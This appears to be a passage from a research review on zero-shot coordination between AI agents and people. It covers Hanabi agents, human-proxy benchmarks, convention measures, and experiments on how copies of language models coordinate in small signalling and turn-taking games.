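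Three participants had an excellent score of 24 in a game with the other-play agent, yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 70 over three games with other-play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who rated themselves most experienced judged the other-play agent more harshly than the other ten did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. They also point out that Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss their play afterwards. Other-play instead assumes a partner who has prepared to play with strangers.

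*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether scores between agents predict human opinion. The researchers measured a range of Hanabi agents without people, then asked 241 people to play with the agents and compared the measurements with their ratings. Cross-play between agents from the same method predicted the ratings only weakly. Cross-play between agents from different methods did not predict them significantly once the researchers left out an agent that moved at random. A random agent is a terrible partner for everyone, so including it can create a correlation that doesn't help predict which competent agent people will prefer.

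People rated off-belief agents among the best. But the ratings measured how people experienced the teamwork, and the earlier experiment shows that opinions and scores can differ. Researchers still need to test whether cross-play predicts the scores that people and agents achieve together.

### A stand-in for human players

Human proxies are a cheaper way to estimate those scores. Dizdarević and colleagues built four for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, two each for two-player and three-player Hanabi. They trained clones to imitate 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved the clones by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play.

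This second stage was necessary because the clones often failed in unfamiliar positions. When paired with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, while the finished proxies did so in at most 0.1%.

The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train an agent against them. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for 1,000 games. The team may train its agent on a small public set of 3,079 human games. In an optional second test, the agent predicts human players' moves in unseen games.

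The table gives the two-player results, with a lower prediction loss meaning better predictions.

| Method | Mean score | Median score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Self-play kept close to a clone | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
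| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The proxies scored 22.76 with each other, so off-belief learning came close to the best available result. Other-play's median is much higher than its mean, probably because it plays well in most games but loses all its lives in many of the rest.

The clone predicted human moves best but was the worst partner. It can predict well in positions that people reach, but its own mistakes soon lead to positions missing from the small public dataset. The best response to a clone predicts people badly but cooperates well, because it plays the move it rates highest even when people would often choose another.

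In three-player Hanabi, the best entry was DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025. It scored 14.62 when its prompt described the players' conventions, though it played only 100 games. The proxies scored 20.86 when they played with each other.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether their proxies resembled people. The two-player proxies' most likely move matched the human move 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less than for the original clones. They also gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. But these checks used recorded games, and the researchers leave direct tests with people for future work.

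All the recorded players used the H-Group conventions, the hanab.live community's own system. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players combine its strategies differently, so the games vary. An agent that does well with the proxies might still confuse a family that plays its own way.

The public games also come from strong play, with two-player scores that average 23.37 and never fall below 13. Bard and colleagues noticed a related problem in online games, where people often quit as soon as a perfect score was out of reach. A collection of finished games therefore tends to leave out some of the mistakes a good partner would have to handle.

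### Hints about one card that mean another

A proxy can match people on average and still lack some of their conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked for those conventions play by play. They used the convention gap. For N plays, let pₖ be the probability that play k costs a life, judging only by the visible cards and a literal reading of the hints. The gap is

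Δ = (1/N) Σₖ pₖ − (number of failed plays)/N

If ten plays each have a 40% chance of failing and only one fails, the gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points.

The gap for the human games was 26.2 points. For off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. This rise supports the measure, since level 1 agents should have almost no conventions.

A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 averaged 24.16 points per game, compared with 18.52 for the people. Agents and people could still play badly together because some of their conventions differ.

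Fukushima and Puphal divided the plays by situation to find the differences. The table shows each situation's share of all plays and its convention gap in percentage points. The last two rows overlap with the others because a player may already have had hints about the card.

| When the player plays the card | People: share | People: gap | Level 5: share | Level 5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a colour hint about it | 29.0% | 40.9 | 40.4% | 40.3 |
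| Just after a rank hint about it | 24.5% | 20.1 | 24.3% | 11.9 |
| Some time after a hint about it | 41.1% | 16.8 | 33.7% | 6.4 |
| Just after a colour hint about another card | 2.6% | 61.3 | 0.3% | 13.7 |
| Just after a rank hint about another card | 1.3% | 41.1 | 0.2% | 10.3 |

People and level-5 agents agree closely on the most important convention, that a colour hint means the card should be played now. Based only on the literal content of the hints, 41% of the level-5 agents' plays of these cards would be expected to fail, but only 0.8% did.

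The big difference is in hints that imply something about a card they don't describe. Suppose the red stack is empty and you already know that one of your cards is a 2. Your partner spends a token to tell you that the 2 is red. You can't play a red 2 yet, so you infer that your partner can see a red 1 in your hand, in the position your group has agreed on for such cases. You play the card in that position without having received a direct hint about it.

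In Hanabi, a hint about one card can indirectly prompt a player to play another, which players call a finesse. In 193 cases where someone played an unhinted card just after a colour hint about another card, the chance of failure was 69.6% if hints were read literally, but players failed only 5.7% of the time. These indirect hints are rare, but their gap is so large that they account for about 2.1 of the 4.5 points between people and level 5, when each situation's contribution is calculated as its share multiplied by its gap.

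Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to develop this convention, because agents at each level interpret a hint only as the level below would have used it. Adding levels might not help. In the situations that people and agents share, the agents' gaps became much more like people's between levels 1 and 2, but level 5 was not significantly closer than level 2. The agents' scores with Clone Bot also rose mostly between levels 1 and 2.

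We can't infer from the size of a gap how many points a convention is worth. Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. The agents often played it a turn later instead, and lost only about two points per game. When the researchers blocked eight situations together, the agents lost 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each situation separately added up to 0.77. A pair can work around one missing convention more easily than several. Nobody can run the same test for indirect hints, because the agents hardly ever use them.

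The games that Dizdarević and colleagues released showed almost the same pattern. But both sets of games came from a community that teaches finesses, so casual players may be closer to the agents in this respect.

Fukushima and Puphal also found that clones trained on human games kept the conventions that people share with the agents, but lost the ones that only people use. If the benchmark's proxies have the same weakness, off-belief learning's score of 21.04 may overstate how well it would play with people, because the proxies would seldom have given clues that required the agent to recognise a finesse.

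### A trial with enough agents

Most trials with people compare only a few agents, so they can show that one agent is a better partner than another but not whether cross-play predicts human results in general. With five agents, even a correlation of 0.85 between cross-play and human scores would not be statistically significant at the 5% level, while with twenty agents a correlation of 0.45 would be.

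A suitable trial would therefore need about twenty competent agents, including several from each training method and some written by hand. Some should score well in cross-play but be likely to confuse people, and others should score poorly but be likely to suit them. The same agents should also play with the human proxies, to test whether the proxies predict human scores better than cross-play does.

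The number of games would be manageable. The standard error in the other-play trial implies that scores with one agent had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two agents would therefore require about 120 games with each. Twenty agents would require 2,400 games, or 400 people playing six games each. Using the same decks for every agent would reduce the number of games needed.

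Participants should also play with people, because otherwise a low score with an agent may reflect the difficulty of playing with any stranger. Even human experts did poorly with beginners in the piKL3 trial. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a study in which 94 people each played two games of Hanabi with another person and two with each of two agents.

In that trial, Hu and colleagues hid which partners were programs by giving everyone random usernames and making the agents wait longer before moves they were less certain about.

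The organisers would need to recruit newcomers, experienced players who don't share a system, and players who know the H-Group conventions, then analyse each group separately. The first game with each partner would measure coordination between strangers, and later games would show how much people and agents adapt. The organisers should treat scores and opinions as separate outcomes.

If cross-play predicted first-game scores in all three groups, researchers would have good reason to use it in Hanabi. If the proxies predicted scores only for players who know the H-Group conventions, they would be useful stand-ins for that community but not for people in general. Researchers would still need to test a game other than Hanabi, because none of these results would show that the same relationship holds in cooking or driving tasks.

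## Is it enough that two agents are alike? Evidence from language models

Using oneself as a model of a partner should be easiest when the partner is a copy. Two instances of one language model have the same weights, so each could in principle work out what the other will do by imagining itself in the other's position, as Self Other-Modeling does with its own network. Copies agree very often when both must give the same answer to the same question, but they are much less reliable when they have different jobs, such as sending a signal and interpreting it.

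### Nine small games

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models in nine games simple enough that one can see why a team failed. Three are about signals: the cat-and-dog game, a ten-round version of it, and a harder ten-round version in which Alice presses a button without knowing which signal Bob will see. In two others, both versions of Tiny Hanabi, the first player's move can reveal which card she holds.

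Two more games require the players to take turns. In Narrow Tunnel, they must pass each other at a spot with room for only one. In Brittle Bridge, they must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. In one of the last two games, the players must choose the same one of five levers, although each player sees the levers under its own numbering. In the other, they must find the same high-payoff cell in a large table.

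The researchers used two kinds of agent. A text agent reads a description of the game and its own role, then chooses one action at a time. A code agent writes a program for both players before the game starts. Self-play pairs two instances of one model in different roles for text agents, and the two halves of one program for code agents. The researchers warned every agent in its instructions that its partner would be independent and asked it to aim for a high cross-play score.

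Text agents still did badly in the cat-and-dog game, where showing the pet guarantees 5 points. Over 100 self-play games, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. But in one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, then used its usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code "the natural convention" and guessed the wrong animal.

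Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical instance of themselves. A model with a consistent idea of which code is natural should then be able to use that code and score 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 showed the pet in about 5% of games, down from about 75%, and in the rest it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so the best he can do is take 0.5 points. The expected score is therefore at most 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.7.

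Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the game well when they didn't know that they faced a copy. When they saw a dog, they showed it to Bob more than 95% of the time. Once they knew, they did so only about half the time, and as Bob they guessed more often instead of taking the safe 0.5 points.

### What a copy has to get right

A short calculation shows why knowing that the partner is a copy isn't enough. Suppose a model always uses one of the two light codes. As Alice, it turns the light on for a cat with probability a and for a dog otherwise. As Bob, it takes "on" to mean a cat with probability b. The codes match with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and the team gains 10 points if they do and loses 10 if they don't. The expected score is therefore

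10(2a − 1)(2b − 1)

If the model picks a code at random each time, a and b are both 0.5 and the score is 0. If it favours the same code 80% of the time in both roles, the score is 3.6. Signalling beats the 5 points from showing the pet only if the model favours that code more than 85% of the time.

Being consistent within each role isn't enough either. A model that uses "on" to signal a cat 95% of the time as Alice, but takes it to mean a dog 95% of the time as Bob, scores −8.1 on average when paired with a copy of itself.

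When Alice learns that Bob is a copy of her, she knows that he has the same a and b as she does, but she still doesn't know their values. She can imagine what she would do as Bob, but if her answer varies between attempts, the real Bob may give a different one. She also loses an obvious reason for caution, which may be why the models took more risks.

The code agents show how much this stability varies between models. Hayler and colleagues had five models each write six programs for the cat-and-dog game. The table gives the average scores.

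| Model | One program with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 kept writing compatible programs, while Claude and DeepSeek often contradicted their own earlier ones. The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so two matches and one mismatch would give Grok's 3.33. Even so, GPT-5.2's two results differ strikingly. When it writes a program, it chooses Alice's code and Bob's interpretation together, whereas a text agent has to choose them in separate conversations.

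### When both have to give the same answer

Copies do much better if they have the same job. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching their partner's answer, and a third group earned one for giving a different answer.

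When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. When neither was rewarded, every model agreed with its copy more often than two people agreed with each other. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

The first group's answers measure how alike the agents are to begin with, and the change in the other two groups' answers shows how much the agents adjust to the task. Models start out alike and become more so when matching is rewarded. This likeness helps them match but hinders them when they need to differ, as in Narrow Tunnel, where one player has to go first and the other has to wait.

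Ballestero and colleagues also told some models that their partner was an identical copy. This changed what the models wrote in their reasoning but had little effect on how often they agreed. In a matching game, a model's favourite answer is a good choice whether or not it has been told who its partner is.

These results are compatible with the failures in the cat-and-dog game. An agreement rate of 72% is excellent when a mismatch is not penalized. In the cat-and-dog game, two agents whose light codes matched 72% of the time would average 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 10 = 4.4 points, less than they would get by showing the pet.

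Two copies of a model can also apply the same rule every time and still fail to match. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had used with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and shuffled the options. With more reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option. Two copies that follow this rule will choose different answers if their lists start with different options.

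Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. A mixed group did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Asking each model to choose the option most culturally relevant to people raised the mixed group's results to the human level or above on both sets, so different models could find a common answer when they shared a hint.

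### Words as focal points

Most reinforcement learning agents receive a game as numbers, but a language model reads a description, and the words can make one option stand out. In Tiny Hanabi, each player holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before choosing. If both choose B, they score 8 whatever their cards are. They can score 10 if the first player uses A and C to show which card she has.

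In the version where either code can earn 10 every time, code agents from different models averaged 9.53. They mostly settled on A for card 1 and C for card 2, because both letters and numbers have a familiar order. A method that ignores the names can't tell the two codes apart, so it would have to take the safe 8.

The same habit lowers scores in the original version, where only the reverse code always earns 10. Some programs used that code, while others followed the alphabet. Programs from different models averaged 6.48, less than they would have scored by always choosing B.

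Hayler and colleagues built another game to test this conflict. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a different lever has a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either choice would work if every agent made it. The payoffs already singled out one lever, and mentioning the arrow gave the agents a second plausible way to coordinate.

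Alphabetical order is also a fragile rule. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the order is reversed in German, where the words are "Katze" and "Hund". Even in English, some agents paired "cat" with "on", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". Changing the signals from "on" and "off" to "red" and "blue" made the GPT models show the pet more often, although the payoffs were the same.

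Meaning is more useful when it connects a signal to what it refers to. In the Hint–Guess game, each card has a number and a letter. The hinter knows which card in the guesser's hand is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. Both players can see both hands. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. If the hinter shows 3C, it matches neither of the guesser's cards, but the guesser can infer that the target is 2B, because the hinter would have shown 1A if the target were 1A.

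Text agents did as well as people in this game. Hayler and colleagues paired four models with one another in four types of situation, including some that required this kind of inference. In three of the types, the models always gave the hint a person would give, and their partners always guessed correctly. In the hardest type, 94% of their hints were the ones a person would give, and they won 92% of the games. The partners were different models, so they succeeded without being copies of each other.

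A person would be unlikely to make some of these failures. In one game, the target was 1B and the hinter showed 1B. GPT-5.4 had a 1B in its hand but guessed 1A, because it had devised a more elaborate code in which 1B stood for something else. Code agents routinely made this kind of mistake. They sorted the cards and matched them by position, which works only with a partner who sorts and counts in the same way.

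### Agreeing on principles in writing

Hayler and colleagues propose that designers of language-model agents share general principles, much as designers who use other-play share a training method. They call these principles a coordination-friendly definition, and every designer adds them to their agent's prompt as a short set of instructions.

Their handwritten version tells an agent to reject a plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent should ask whether it could replace its signalling code with an equivalent one, and whether two similar players could swap roles. If so, it should choose another plan. The table shows how this changed the self-play results of text agents in three games. A game counts as failed if it scored 0 or less in cat-and-dog, 49.5 or less in the ten-round version, or −20 or less in Brittle Bridge.

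| Game and model | Score without | Score with | Failed games without | Failed games with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-and-dog, Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.00 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat-and-dog, GPT-5.2 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 9% | 0% |
| Ten rounds, Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| Ten rounds, GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
| Brittle Bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |
| Brittle Bridge, GPT-5.2 | −13.00 | −13.72 | 10% | 10% |

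In the cat-and-dog game, the instructions worked perfectly, including between different models. All 16 pairings of four models scored 5 in every game, although each pairing played only five games. Examples of good coordination in other games helped less, if at all. The 16 pairings averaged about 3.3 points with no help and 4.3 with examples.

In the ten-round game, players can try a code in the first round, see whether it worked and use what they learned in the other nine. The instructions instead led them to pay for the safe option in every round, which nearly halved Grok's score. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's agents caused fewer disastrous collapses but more often stood waiting for each other to go first. An agent can't follow a ban on arbitrary roles when the game requires one of two identical players to lead.

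The instructions helped code agents less. They improved cross-play in the cat-and-dog and red-arrow games but did little elsewhere. They didn't help text agents in a small version of Hanabi. One typical failure there came from a convention many human players follow, that every hinted card will eventually be playable. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that covered both a useful card and a useless duplicate. GPT-5.2 assumed that Gemini was following the convention, played the duplicate and lost the team's only life.

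The researchers also had a language model write and revise such instructions, keeping the versions that raised cross-play scores in the cat-and-dog game and Brittle Bridge. This produced a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It is less strict than the handwritten version, and Grok did better with it as a text agent. It also brought modest gains when code agents written by different models played together, but not when the same model had written both.

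### Newer models and more reasoning

More capable models don't reliably coordinate better. Hayler and colleagues had three newer models play Alice and measured how often they showed Bob the pet at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
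| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal and Grok 4.5 somewhat. But GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and the large Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B. With GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often concluded that a shared convention existed.

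Gemini changed in the other direction. Gemini 3 Pro had used its own light code, but in a later set of games Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only if it showed the pet every time. It could now play safely with strangers, but it no longer earned the 10 points its predecessor had earned with a copy of itself.

Results from full Hanabi are more encouraging. According to Hayler and colleagues, Ramesh and colleagues found in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) that when different language models played together, scores rose with the models' strength. The best averaged only about 15 points, even with a program to help them make deductions. A stronger model can gain points in Hanabi by planning better, whereas the cat-and-dog game requires almost no planning.

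### Conventions that form between copies

Copies without a stable code can still develop one if they play repeatedly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) set up groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five interactions but didn't know that it belonged to a group.

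Every group converged on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened by about the fifteenth round, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. To see how agreement formed, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 only two letters to choose from, Q and M. It repeated the successful letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

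Treutlein and colleagues' agents were divided over whether to repeat or switch in the two-stage lever game. Copies of Llama 3.1 would rarely disagree about this, because they nearly always repeat after a match.

But the habit of switching makes a mismatch between two copies hard to resolve. If one picked Q and the other M, both are likely to switch, so they mismatch again. The probabilities that Ashery and colleagues report for each letter imply that this would happen about 95% of the time. In a large group, the next partner is usually someone else, which breaks the cycle. Two copies that only meet each other will keep mismatching until one switches and the other doesn't.

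A model's first choice may not show which convention a group of its copies will reach. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose Q and M about equally often, yet its groups favoured M. The bias appeared by the third interaction, because the model treated mirror-image histories differently. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q picked M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M picked Q only 45% of the time.

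Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that these results look the same as those of a model whose training data included the experiment. This kind of game is well known, and a model that recognised it might have learned that the players are supposed to converge. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the agents still have to adapt to whatever conventions they encounter. An agent can't predict which letter its own group will choose just from having learned that groups converge. But that learning could explain why the agents so readily repeat a success, a tendency that copies share.

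All the agents in each group ran the same model, so the experiment can't show how much of the agreement came from the agents' similarity and how much from the shared history. Ashery and colleagues leave groups that mix models for future work.

### Simulating an opponent from its record

A language model can also predict another agent's behaviour from its past actions, without assuming that the two are alike. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in repeated negotiations. In one game, a seller has an item that cost 43 to produce and a buyer can pay up to 63, but neither knows the other's limit. Two ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash agents mostly failed to improve over 20 negotiations, although they could see all the earlier ones.

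Liu and colleagues' agent chooses each message without changing any model's weights. It first comes up with five different strategies and writes a message for each. A second language model then reads the record of past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves, and simulates how the negotiation would continue after each message, playing the opponent's part. The agent sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

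The researchers also prove how far errors in the simulation can mislead the agent. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and let εₕ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the opponent's response at step h, measured by total variation distance. This is the most by which the prediction can misjudge the probability of any set of responses. For any plan, the simulated value V̂ and the true value V then satisfy

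|V̂ − V| ≤ Σₕ εₕ

where the sum covers the opponent's remaining turns. With three turns left and an error of at most 0.05 in each, the agent misjudges a plan by at most 0.15.

With Claude, Qwen and Llama models as the negotiator, this method had the highest average gain in 11 of 12 settings, though several of its leads were within the margin of error. It usually did better than having one model imagine both sides in a single answer. The simulator also got better at identifying the most promising message as the record grew.

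When the negotiator and its opponent both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues used a different model, Flash-Lite, as the simulator "to avoid self-modeling bias". A simulator that also ran on Flash might have predicted well simply because it was a copy of the opponent. The first negotiation has no earlier record to learn from, so the simulator must base its predictions on how it would behave itself. The method therefore helps with repeat partners but offers little evidence about a stranger's first move.

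### Separating likeness from a shared convention

None of these studies varies the agents' similarity independently of the conventions they share. Copies usually share more conventions than different models do, so a high score between copies could come from either. An experiment could separate the two by including copies that use different conventions and different models that use the same one.

The first step is to measure each model's conventions before any pair plays. *ConventionPlay* identifies conventions by finding which policies work well together in a table of cross-play scores. In the cat-and-dog game, researchers could instead ask each model for its choice several hundred times each as Alice and as Bob, which gives a and b for that model.

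The researchers would then give each agent a short record of earlier rounds in which one light code had worked. By choosing the records, they could create four kinds of pair:

| | Records show the same code | Records show opposite codes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Alike, shared convention | Alike, different conventions |
| Different models | Unlike, shared convention | Unlike, different conventions |

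The researchers would need to measure a and b again with each record in place, to check that the records had worked. They would tell the agents in half the pairs of each kind whether their partner was a copy. They would also vary the names and order of the options separately for each agent, so that a rule such as "choose the first one" couldn't be mistaken for a shared convention.

If similarity matters only because it brings shared conventions, copies and different models should score about the same when their codes match, and both should fail when their codes conflict. If copies can also work out each other's choices by reasoning, they should do better than the formula for a and b predicts, especially when they know that they face a copy. In the column with opposite codes, choosing the safe option could be evidence of such reasoning.

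Such a test would need far more games than the five or ten per pairing in Hayler and colleagues' comparisons of text agents. Most scores are close to 10 or −10 when agents use the light, so the standard deviation is about 10. Detecting a two-point difference between two kinds of pair with 80% probability would take about 390 games of each kind, or roughly 1,600 for all four kinds. Testing whether the information about the partner changes that difference would take several times as many.
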